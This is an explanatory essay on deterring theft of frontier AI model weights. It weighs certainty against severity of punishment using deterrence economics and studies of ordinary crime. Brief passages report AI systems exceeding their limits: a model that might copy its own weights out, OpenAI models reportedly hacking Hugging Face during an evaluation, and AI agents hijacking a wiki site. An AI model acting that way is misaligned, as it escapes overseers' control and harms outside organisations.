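# Certainty versus Severity of Punishment in Deterring the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights

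## What would it mean to deter the theft of an AI model?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making people fear the penalty for it. Criminologists have studied it mostly in ordinary crime, where they have long found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. It is less clear whether this finding applies to the theft of valuable technology. The theft of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, is the newest case and may be the hardest. The owner may never notice the theft or may be unable to identify the thief, and even an identified thief may live beyond the reach of any court. Lawmakers can threaten longer prison sentences or spend money to make capture more likely, and these two approaches may have very different effects.

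### What there is to steal

A trained AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful answers, and the finished weights hold most of what the training achieved. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable computers and fairly standard software can run the model.

A stolen copy is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than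 eleven trillion words of output.

A thief can also remove a stolen model's refusals of dangerous requests and use it without the developer watching for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, points out that thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now push developers towards caution. The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. As one indication, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours, and AI has probably contributed to the drop.

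Still, the value of stolen weights is easy to overrate. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more computers and lower costs. The weights reveal the model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it. And if freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, a buyer can wait and get a similar model for free. On this view, the models most worth stealing are those not yet released, especially any that speed up AI research. The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a thief benefits soon after the theft and only briefly, while a prison sentence, if there is one, comes late.

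### A theft that leaves the original in place

Someone who steals model weights copies them, so the developer's copy still works and customers notice no difference. The theft may leave traces in the developer's network records, particularly since a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, but somebody has to look for them.

The owner also cannot get the property back in any useful sense. Recovering a stolen painting undoes most of the harm, but police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot know how many other copies exist. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* quotes the US government's description of the problem, that weights, once out, "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously." The same problem arises with models that developers release on purpose. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but the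 *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a motivated user can find a copy stored elsewhere. Punishment therefore repairs very little of the harm, and its main value is in deterring theft.

People also speak of "stealing" AI in two other senses, and both raise different legal problems. One is *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The distiller sends many questions to the model through its ordinary interface and collects the answers. This copies the model's behaviour, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. Some people still call it theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributed part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to "theft via distillation", as quoted in the law and policy journal Just Security. But the distiller uses access that the developer sells to customers, and may not need even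 that. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that the purchase of other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent.

The other is the theft of know-how, meaning documents, code and ideas about how to build models. A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of this kind of theft for taking the company's AI secrets. Know-how can be worth as much as weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Know-how can also leave in a conversation, or in the memory of an engineer who lawfully changes jobs, whereas a terabyte file of weights has to travel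 over a network or on a disk. The two thefts overlap somewhat, because weights reveal some of the methods behind them, and Banerjee suspects that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken the secrets as well.

### Four kinds of thief

RAND sorts attackers by resources and skill, which is sensible for building defences. For deterrence, it is more useful to sort them by what they want and what they stand to lose.

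The *insider* is an employee or contractor with authorised access who takes material without permission. The motive may be money, a better position at a competitor, or the belief that everyone should have the model. Besides their liberty, insiders risk losing a well-paid career, a reputation in a small field and, for foreign nationals, often the right to stay in the country. Recent allegations at OpenAI illustrate the type, though none concerns weights. OpenAI says a former employee sent more than a hundred files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

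A *criminal group* wants money. It could sell the weights, demand a ransom for keeping them private, or run the model without its safeguards to commit fraud and break into other systems. Banerjee imagines that a state might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but then gives reasons to doubt it. The group's members risk prison if they live in or travel to a country that will arrest them. They have no respectable career to lose, and exposure would probably hurt them less than it would hurt anyone else on this list.

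A *rival company* might steal a competitor's best model to use internally or learn from without paying to train it. A company that does this can lose lawsuits, customers and government contracts. It can't be imprisoned, but its executives can be if prosecutors tie them to the theft. Even an accusation can force a company to defend itself in public. After Apple sued OpenAI and several former Apple employees over confidential hardware information, OpenAI replied that it knew of nothing to support the claim, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI says it has seen no evidence supporting Apple's trade secret theft* reports.

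The last type of thief is the *state intelligence service*, which wants the model for espionage and cyber operations, for weapons work, or to help its country's developers catch up. Its officers work at home, under their government's protection, and will seldom be tried in a foreign court. The state itself risks sanctions, retaliation and diplomatic damage. It also risks losing its access to the developer's systems, since a developer that discovers one theft will make the next one harder.

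These four often work together. An intelligence service may recruit an insider, and a rival company may hire one without asking many questions. The parties share the gain, but the insider bears most of the risk of prison, so a criminal penalty may deter the insider even when it doesn't deter whoever is paying. No prison sentence can deter a model that copies its own weights out. That possibility looks less fanciful since July 2026. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face that month during an evaluation.

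### The vocabulary of deterrence

Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks of copying the weights of its newest model for a future employer, but decides against it because she might go to prison. This is *general deterrence*, the effect of the threat of punishment on people who have not yet offended. Now suppose she does copy the weights and goes to prison, where she cannot steal the next model. Preventing crime by locking up the offender is called *incapacitation*. A longer sentence can reduce crime in either way, so it is easy to mistake the effect of incapacitation for deterrence. For weight theft by insiders, incapacitation probably adds little, because few employers would let a convicted thief near another frontier model, and the stolen copy remains usable while she is in prison. It would do more against a member of a criminal group who would otherwise have moved on to the next developer.

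*Certainty* is the probability that an offence leads to punishment. For the engineer to be punished, the company must notice the copying, investigators must trace it to her, police must be able to arrest her and a court must convict her. The probability of being caught, whether or not punishment follows, is called *certainty of apprehension*. *Severity* is how harsh the punishment is, chiefly the length of the prison sentence. A law that doubled the sentence for stealing weights would raise only severity, while better monitoring of the servers that hold the weights would raise only certainty.

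*Celerity* is how soon punishment follows the offence. If a developer takes two years to discover that its weights were copied, punishment is already two years late before any investigation begins. The response can be faster when there is physical evidence. According to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026. Police had a suspect in custody by 9 October, and a judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027. The accused, a former engineer at the company, has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Copying weights may leave no comparable physical evidence.

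Most arguments about penalties depend on the *marginal effect*, the change in offending caused by a small change in certainty or severity from its present level. A penalty can deter many people even if increasing it would deter almost nobody else. The engineer would very likely behave differently if weight theft were legal, but the law already threatens people who steal trade secrets. A legislator therefore needs to know whether one more year on the sentence, or a slightly better chance of detection, would stop somebody whom the existing threat does not.

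### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. No developer or government appears to have confirmed one between then and early December 2026.

That statement needs a qualification. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. Both leaks came from selected outsiders to whom the developer had already given the weights. Nobody had to break into the developer's own systems, which is presumably why these leaks do not count as theft in the stricter sense. They still show that an owner can do little once the weights have leaked.

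There have also been near misses. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess the model's location. They used the model but are not reported to have copied its weights.

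The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance, because a theft becomes public only if the owner notices it and someone discloses it, and companies do not always volunteer bad news. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. CryptoSlate, summarising the *New York Times*, says that executives told staff that April but informed neither the public nor the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later, in July 2024. Their silence may have been defensible, since the intruder had not reached the systems that house the models and the executives believed that this was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. More recently, according to a September article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site until after Reuters had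 reported it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also runs a non-public channel through which six large developers share intelligence about threats.

If there have been *N* thefts, and each has an independent probability *d* of becoming public, then the probability of hearing about none of them is (1 − *d*)^*N*. Silence is therefore strong evidence that *N* is zero if *d* is close to one, but weak evidence if *d* is close to zero, because we would then expect silence even after several thefts. The value of *d* surely varies with the thief. An activist who steals a model in order to publish it reveals the theft in doing so, so the public record is good evidence that no one has done this with a leading closed model. A criminal group looking for buyers runs some risk of exposure. An intelligence service that uses the weights secretly might leave no trace in the public record.

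The lack of recorded thefts also makes deterrence hard to study directly. Without knowing how many thefts occur, researchers can't measure whether the rate changes when a penalty does. The lack of recorded thefts doesn't prove that current penalties work either, since good security, a shortage of willing thieves or a failure to notice thefts would produce the same record. For now, evidence about what deters people from stealing weights has to come from people who committed other crimes.

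## Why might the chance of being caught matter more than the sentence?

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that certainty of punishment deters better than severity. People dread even a small evil if they cannot escape it, he thought, but the hope of escape can dispel their fear of a much greater one. He therefore wanted mild laws, enforced by vigilant magistrates and unrelenting judges.

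The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew a different lesson from a similar observation. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that the profit of a crime is usually more certain than the punishment and arrives sooner, so the punishment must be severe enough to make up for the difference. On this view, if the police catch half as many thieves, the courts can compensate with harsher sentences, though Beccaria's remark about hope suggests that this wouldn't work.

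### Becker's model

Two centuries later, the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, noted that people with experience of the courts still tended to agree with Beccaria, although no prominent theory explained why. Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the crime offers more expected utility (the value they place on each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) than other uses of the same time.

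Let *Y* be the offender's income from the crime, including any satisfaction it brings, *f* the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and *p* the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the crime is

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*).

The first term covers the case where the offender is punished, and the second covers the case where the offender is not. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) compares the decision to buying a lottery ticket.

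To compare certainty with severity, we can raise each by one per cent and see which does more to spoil the crime. A one per cent rise in *p* moves a little probability from the good outcome to the bad one, and the offender's loss is proportional to *p*[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)]. A one per cent rise in *f* makes the bad outcome slightly worse, and the loss is proportional to *pfU*′(*Y* − *f*), where *U*′(*Y* − *f*) is the value of one more dollar to somebody who is already paying the penalty. Dividing both by *pf* shows that certainty has the larger effect when

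[*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)] / *f* > *U*′(*Y* − *f*).

The left side is the average value of a dollar between the punished income and the unpunished one, and the right side is the value of a dollar at the punished income. The left side can be larger only if dollars become more valuable to people as they get richer. Such people prefer risk, and would rather toss a coin for $2,000 than take $1,000 for certain. For people who dislike risk, dollars matter most when they have the fewest, so a heavier penalty hurts more than a likelier one. For people who are risk-neutral, the two sides are equal.

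The same ranking applies to *elasticities*, which here measure the percentage change in the number of offences for a one per cent change in the probability or severity of punishment. Becker concluded that if offenders respond more to probability than to severity, they must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. This conclusion mostly restates the judges' belief in economic terms and reveals little new about criminals. It also makes the belief depend on a preference for risk that many offenders may not have.

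### Punishing rarely but heavily

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the *expected punishment*, the probability of punishment multiplied by the loss it causes. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock asking why it should matter whether a criminal faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. Both average about three and a half days in prison.

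Catching offenders takes officers, laboratories and courts, so a government that halves the probability of punishment, *p*, and doubles the penalty, *f*, saves money without changing what a risk-neutral offender expects to lose. The same reasoning supports repeating this until the probability is close to zero and the penalty is enormous, and it is stronger still if offenders dislike risk. Becker thought that these savings, which were obvious and had no apparent offsetting cost, might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but seldom.

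Becker recommended the policy only within limits. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems far too harsh, in which case raising *f* lowers *p*. If offenders prefer risk, the best policy generally uses moderate levels of both *p* and *f*. Becker also corrected Bentham's rule that punishment should become more severe as it becomes less certain, which holds only if the government cannot change the probability of punishment. When a government controls both probability and severity, the best levels of the two often rise together, because a more harmful crime justifies more police work as well as a heavier penalty.

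### Why the second decade in prison adds less than the first

Becker's *f* is a sum of money, and a $20,000 fine is twice a $10,000 fine. Prison is different because the offender serves the years one after another, and the last may be far in the future. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) analyzes what follows if people give less weight to distant years, which economists call *discounting*.

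Suppose a person discounts the future at a steady rate *r*. The burden of a sentence of *s* years, as it appears to that person beforehand, is

*D*(*s*) = (1 − e^(−*rs*)) / *r*.

The burden of a sentence, *D*(*s*), is measured in years in prison starting now, at full weight. If *r* is 0.1, which is an illustration and not an estimate, then *D*(10) is 6.3 and *D*(20) is 8.6. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty therefore adds 37 per cent to the expected punishment, while doubling the probability of being caught adds 100 per cent. No increase in the sentence can match that, because *D*(*s*) never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 10, so even an endless sentence would add only 58 per cent to the burden of ten years.

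Discounting makes Becker's puzzle look less strange. At the same discount rate, a coin toss between five and fifteen years in prison has an average burden of 5.9, less than the 6.3 of a certain ten years. Someone who discounts therefore acts as if they prefer risk when facing prison, even if they have no taste for gambling. Discounting also makes Tullock's two threats unequal, because the burden of a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years is about a third less than that of a one-in-100 chance of one year.

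The case for punishing rarely but heavily is also weaker if the first year in prison is much worse than later years. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a state starts with four-year sentences and a 30 per cent chance of capture. If every year in prison is equally bad and nobody discounts the future, five-year sentences let the state cut the chance of capture to 24 per cent without weakening deterrence, and the average prison time per offence stays at 1.2 years. But if the first year carries a burden of 200 and each later year only 10, the state can cut the chance only to 28.75 per cent, and the average prison time rises to 1.44 years, so the state saves little on police and spends more on prisons. In a related example, the best sentence is one year, with an 11 per cent chance of capture, although the law would allow thirty years.

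The chance of being caught does not always matter more. Prison might become harder to bear as it goes on, for instance because separation from a family hurts more each year. Polinsky and Shavell show that raising the sentence then deters more than raising the probability of being caught by the same proportion. If the burden is the square of the number of years and the probability is one half, raising a ten-year sentence by a fifth lifts the expected burden from 50 to 72, while raising the probability by a fifth lifts it only to 60. Severity also matters more to patient people. For a very patient person with a discount rate *r* of 0.02, doubling a ten-year sentence adds 82 per cent to the expected burden, nearly as much as the 100 per cent added by doubling the probability. Many criminologists believe that offenders are less patient than other people, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that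 we should expect this, since distant punishments worry impatient people least. But an engineer who spent a decade training for a career may be more patient than the average burglar.

### Losses that do not depend on the sentence

The career and reputation that an insider puts at risk are examples of *informal sanctions*, losses that follow from capture whatever the sentence. If *K* stands for these losses, measured in the same units as *D*(*s*), the expected punishment becomes

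*p*(*K* + *D*(*s*)).

Doubling *p* doubles the whole expression. Doubling *s* increases only the second part, so the larger *K* is, the smaller the percentage increase from a longer sentence. The table gives illustrative figures for the percentage increase in expected punishment from doubling various sentences, with *r* = 0.1 and three values of *K*. Doubling *p* instead would add 100 per cent in every cell.

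| Sentence doubled | *K* = 0 | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year to 2 | 90% | 14% | 8% |
| 5 years to 10 | 61% | 27% | 17% |
| 10 years to 20 | 37% | 21% | 14% |
| 20 years to 40 | 14% | 9% | 6% |

Without informal sanctions, doubling a short sentence raises expected punishment almost as much as doubling the chance of being caught, but doubling the sentence adds proportionally less as sentences get longer. When informal sanctions are large, doubling even a short sentence adds little, because a year or two in prison is small compared with those sanctions. For a ten-year sentence, the elasticity of expected punishment with respect to the sentence falls from 0.58 when *K*, the size of the informal sanctions, is zero to 0.23 when *K* is 10. The elasticity with respect to the probability of being caught is always one.

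Polinsky and Shavell discussed this kind of offender when writing about white-collar crime. The stigma and lost earning power may come mainly from having been in prison at all, and depend little on how long the person was there. They inferred that moderate sentences with a fairly high chance of capture may be the best policy for such people.

Treating *K* as fixed is a simplification. A very long sentence attracts publicity and may further damage the thief's reputation, which would make severity matter somewhat more. But many of these losses don't require a conviction. An employer can dismiss a thief on evidence that would never satisfy a jury, so *K* may be more likely than prison. That would make detection matter more than the formula implies, which fits Nagin's conclusion in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. The losses do depend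 on people finding out about the theft, so if a company discovers it and quietly lets the employee resign, the thief may avoid most of *K*.

### Impatience, empty pockets and small chances

The common explanation that criminals live for the moment only partly accounts for the weakness of long sentences. Steady discounting reduces the weight of a year in prison by the same proportion for each further year of delay, so the last years of a long sentence lose the most weight. *Present bias* instead marks down everything that is not immediate. In its simplest form, it multiplies the entire future punishment by some factor below one, say one half. The threat is then half as strong, but doubling the chance of being caught still adds 100 per cent to it, and doubling a ten-year sentence still adds 37 per cent. By itself, present bias therefore gives neither certainty nor severity an advantage.

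Present bias is a reason to favour celerity, or swift punishment. *The Criminal Law as a Threat System* (Van Den Haag, 1982) compares slow punishment with the harm from smoking and overeating, which people know about but disregard because it comes late. Even at a steady discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a two-year delay makes a punishment weigh about 18 per cent less with the offender. A present-biased offender might respond much more to a penalty within days, such as losing a job, than to any penalty after a trial. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) ranks celerity second in the research findings, behind certainty and ahead of severity.

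An offender's wealth also limits how severe punishment can be. A fine costs society little because somebody else receives the money, whereas imprisonment costs the public money on top of what the prisoner suffers. If offenders could pay any fine, there would be little reason to imprison them for deterrence, and the economics paper *Deterred or Detained* derives an optimal prison term of zero in that case. But a court can't collect more than an offender has. Once the fine reaches that amount, a government can increase the expected fine only by catching more offenders, or it can turn to prison, which has diminishing returns. Limited wealth is therefore a reason to favour certainty over severity for individuals, but a much weaker one for a large company, which can pay a bigger fine.

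So far the offender has known the probability of punishment and used it correctly. Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in their prospect theory, found that people often give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. This can make a rare but terrible punishment more frightening than its true probability warrants, but it can also weaken the effect of an increase in certainty. Suppose a 1 per cent chance of punishment feels like 4 per cent and a 2 per cent chance feels like 6. Doubling the true probability then increases the felt one by only half. With *r* = 0.1 and no informal sanctions, this still deters more than doubling a ten-year sentence, but less than doubling a five-year one.

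Some people, by contrast, round a small enough chance of being caught down to zero, so the sentence doesn't deter them until the chance is large enough to notice. People also tend to give more weight to a step from very likely to certain than to an equal step in the middle of the range, which is close to Beccaria's point about hope. Whether misjudged probabilities strengthen the case for certainty therefore depends on the starting probability and on whether a particular offender exaggerates a remote danger or ignores it.

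### The objection that certainty and severity multiply

Some scholars think it is a mistake to treat certainty and severity as rivals. Van den Haag argued that people avoid legal dangers as they avoid natural ones, in proportion to both the size of the injury and the risk of suffering it. In a 1975 book he wrote that neither certainty nor severity "can substitute for the other." He thought Beccaria and Bentham emphasized certainty because eighteenth-century penalties were extremely harsh and, perhaps for that reason, courts applied them haphazardly. A country with mild and reliable punishments might instead need harsher ones.

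Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, calculate the expected punishment for a crime as the probability of arrest, times the probability of conviction after arrest, times the sentence. If the police arrest 40 per cent of offenders, the courts convict half of those and the average sentence is ten years, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. If any of the three factors is zero, the expected punishment is zero. Horst Entorf, in a survey of deterrence models, repeats the claim that severe punishment does not deter without a credible threat of detection and conviction.

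Mendes and McDonald also objected that many studies finding no effect of severity had added the formula's three components together, as if a sentence could deter independently of the chance of receiving it. They reviewed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. The analyses that added the components almost never found an effect of severity, while 15 of the 24 that multiplied them did. A null result on sentence length may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of equation.

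The objection is sound as a claim about *levels*. If *p* is zero, then *p*(*K* + *D*(*s*)) is zero, and even a hundred-year sentence deters nobody. Severity also matters more as certainty rises. At *r* = 0.1, lengthening a ten-year sentence by one year adds 0.35 to the burden if the offender is sure of punishment, but only 0.0035 if the chance is one in a hundred. The flat claim that severity does not matter is therefore wrong.

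Van den Haag's claim that certainty and severity are symmetrical is less secure. With no prison sentence, the expected punishment would still be *pK*, so a higher chance of being caught would still deter somewhat through informal sanctions. A longer sentence has no effect if there is no chance of being caught. Part of *K* probably depends on the law, because exposure would be less disgraceful if the act were not a crime. But some of the loss would remain, because an employer has reason to dismiss somebody who takes its secrets whether or not a court would send that person to prison.

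The objection doesn't settle which *marginal* change deters more. The expression *pD*(*s*) is also a product, yet doubling *p* still adds 100 per cent to it, while doubling *s* adds 37 per cent. Certainty and severity have equal effects in Mendes and McDonald's example because the example counts every year of prison at full weight, making ten years exactly twice as bad as five. Discounting and informal sanctions call that assumption into question.

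*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, by Mendes, uses 1970 figures for American states to compare the effects of small increases in certainty and severity. In the multiplicative form of the equation, a one per cent rise in the arrest rate for burglary went with about 0.52 per cent fewer burglaries, and a one per cent rise in time served with 0.31 per cent fewer. Mendes argued that this gap was an artefact, because the number of arrests appears twice in the equation, as the numerator of the arrest rate and the denominator of the conviction rate. Combining the two reduces the effect of a one per cent rise in arrests to 0.05 per cent. But this smaller figure describes what happens when the police make more arrests and the courts convict no more people than before. A government trying to raise certainty would hardly aim for that, so the rearrangement does not show that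 certainty matters less.

*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* also argues that policy can ignore attitudes to risk, because these belong to individuals and policy deals with whole populations. This seems mistaken. A crime rate is the sum of individual decisions, as Durlauf and Nagin's version of Becker's model makes explicit, so if most potential offenders discount later years in prison, the crime rate will reflect that.

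A fairer objection is that equal percentage changes can require very unequal effort. Polinsky and Shavell compare equal percentage changes because an extra year and an extra percentage point have no common unit. But raising the chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 2 means punishing one more offender in every hundred, while raising it from 40 per cent to 80 means punishing forty more. A chance above 50 per cent cannot be doubled at all. A legislature can double the maximum sentence with a single vote, although the extra years cost money if courts impose them. A given percentage increase in certainty can therefore deter more than the same percentage increase in severity and still cost more to achieve.

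## What do studies of ordinary crime show?

Becker's model can rank certainty and severity only for a given kind of offender, so only evidence can show which deters real people more. Criminologists and economists have gathered such evidence for about sixty years, mostly on theft, violence and drug offences in the United States.

### Why the early comparisons failed

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers tested whether American states with more certain or more severe punishment had less crime. They measured certainty by dividing the number of people sent to prison by the number of reported crimes, and severity by the median time prisoners served.

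Nagin finds two serious flaws in this method. It cannot separate deterrence from incapacitation, and it overlooks the effect of crime on punishment. A state with a crime wave may fill its prisons and have to release people early, so short sentences would coincide with high crime even if sentence length deterred no one. Or its voters may demand longer sentences, which would hide a real deterrent effect. The same doubts apply to the 1970 state figures that Mendes used.

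In the 1990s, researchers began to follow states over many years but replaced certainty and severity with a single measure, the number of prisoners per head. A state that imprisons 100 people a year for two years each will hold 200 prisoners, and so will a state that imprisons 20 people a year for ten years each. A study of prisoner numbers can't distinguish between these policies, though legislators have to choose between them.

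Methods have improved since then. In *Crime and the Labor Market*, Hjalmarsson, Machin and Pinotti (2024) counted three papers on crime in leading economics journals in 1990 and 93 in 2023. Almost none of the empirical papers before 1999 had a design that could separate cause from correlation, but more than 70 per cent of the whole collection did. Researchers can seldom randomise punishment ethically, so most look for situations in which similar people happen to face different penalties.

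### Longer sentences under better tests

In Florida, a 17-year-old who commits a serious crime normally faces a juvenile court, but an 18-year-old faces an adult court and a longer time behind bars. Hardly anything else changes on an 18th birthday, so if the heavier threat deters, offending should drop suddenly at that age. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) looked for this drop in the records of about 64,000 young people whom the police had first arrested before the age of 17. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by about 2 per cent, which could easily be chance, and they could rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. They also estimated that making sentences 10 per cent longer would reduce young people's offending by 1.3 per cent at most. Impatience could explain such a small effect, as Lee and McCrary (2005) noted in an earlier version, *Crime, Punishment,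 and Myopia*.

The Florida records also show how easily incapacitation can be mistaken for deterrence. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports rearrest rates for young people by their age at a later arrest. Of those arrested just before their eighteenth birthday, 17.9 per cent were arrested again within 30 days, compared with 8.4 per cent of those arrested just after it. The likely reason is that more of the 18-year-olds were still in custody. A researcher who only counted arrests by age might have concluded that the threat of adult courts deterred crime.

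Ignorance can't fully explain why teenagers respond weakly when the law begins to treat them differently at 18. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey that asked young men about both their crimes and their expectations. As Nagin reports, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average when they reached the age of majority, so they had noticed at least part of the change. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

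Longer sentences did not visibly deter adults in Richmond, Virginia, either. Under Project Exile, federal prosecutors took on gun crimes by people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect when they compared adult homicide arrests in Richmond with juvenile ones, and the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends.

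California's three-strikes law of 1994 threatened a much harsher punishment. A "strike" is a conviction for a serious or violent felony, and a person with two strikes faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had also been tried twice for such felonies but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The outcome of a trial depends partly on witnesses, lawyers and the state of the jails, so the two groups should be otherwise similar. Nagin reports that the arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower for people with two strikes, while Roodman puts the main estimate for California at 15 per cent.

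Even that is a small response to a much longer sentence. Helland and Tabarrok assumed that the law raised the typical sentence from 64 months to 22 years, roughly a fourfold increase, which gives an elasticity of about −0.12. Discounting explains some of this, because at the illustrative discount rate of 0.1 used earlier, 22 years in prison weighs only about 2.2 times as much as 64 months. But a 15 per cent fall in arrests is still a weak response to a threat that feels twice as heavy, and by Helland and Tabarrok's estimate the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

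Prison had its clearest effect when the threatened term was short and imminent. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matt Kowalski worked with probation offices in New Jersey on 198 people who owed court-ordered payments and could afford them. They randomly chose some to receive a formal notice that they had violated probation and could go to jail. Roodman reports that 39 per cent of this group eventually paid in full, compared with 13 per cent of those handled as usual. A third group received the notice along with community service and help finding a job. Of these, 34 per cent paid in full, so the additions seem to have achieved nothing.

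These are the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin considers convincing. He reads them together as evidence of *diminishing returns*, meaning that the crime rate falls steeply as sentences increase over the first months or years, then levels off as they get longer. He estimates that the gain from lengthening an already long sentence is "small, possibly zero."

### Police and the chance of being caught

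Some changes in policing have let researchers test the effect of certainty unusually cleanly. In September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to deter, changed less. In Washington, D.C., officials raised the terrorism alert level four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence on the Mall reportedly increased by half during the alerts, and crime there fell by more than chance would explain. Nagin considers this kind of evidence the most convincing because street crime did not cause the alerts.

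Experiments support this. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen high-crime places, and calls to the police about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin also describes Anthony Braga's review of nine such programmes, seven of which significantly reduced crime. Braga found no sign that crime moved to the surrounding streets.

Nagin thinks these patrols work mainly because a thief who sees an officer doesn't attempt the theft. He calls police in this role *sentinels*, as opposed to officers who catch people afterwards. He found little evidence that faster responses to calls or better investigations make capture more likely, partly because most victims call well after the offender has left.

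DNA registers help identify offenders only after a crime, but they still appear to deter strongly. According to *Where Left and Right Both Go Wrong on Criminal Justice* (Washington Monthly, 2026), a review of a book by the economist Jennifer Doleac, Denmark's collection of DNA from people charged with felonies reduced their later conviction rate by 42 per cent. A register should also make reoffenders easier to convict, so offending may have fallen even more. If this result is right, better detection can deter people without any visible guard, provided they know about it.

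In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. An earlier survey by Jonathan Klick and Tabarrok, which Roodman uses, put the elasticity of crime with respect to policing at −0.35. At that elasticity, 10 per cent more policing would reduce crime by about 3.5 per cent, roughly three times the effect of 10 per cent longer sentences in the California study.

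These elasticities don't directly compare certainty and severity, because 10 per cent more police may not make capture 10 per cent more likely. They are closer to what a government wants to know, since it can hire officers but can't directly set the chance of capture. Roodman estimated that the three-strikes law added about $300 million to California's prison costs in 2010. The same money would have raised police spending by 1.9 per cent and, at an elasticity of −0.35, prevented about 19,000 crimes a year. Durlauf and Nagin also favour moving money from prisons to police, but call their conclusion tentative.

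### Certainty of what?

A government could try to raise the chance of arrest, prosecution, conviction or imprisonment. According to Nagin, the evidence that certainty deters crime is almost entirely about arrest, so his conclusion covers only the certainty of apprehension. Research on police patrols therefore isn't evidence that a mandatory prison sentence after conviction would deter crime, even though such a sentence would also make punishment more certain.

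*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, puts this more strongly, saying there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Nagin claims only that research on policing and perceptions doesn't address these later stages. The institute's wording is easy to misread as a finding that they don't matter.

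His five studies contain mixed evidence. Turning 18 makes prison after an arrest both more likely and longer, but young people in Florida barely reacted. In New Jersey, the probation offices already knew who had not paid, so the notice could have made jail more likely but not detection, and payments tripled. One plausible explanation is that the later stages matter most when detection is already close to certain and people expect it to have no consequences.

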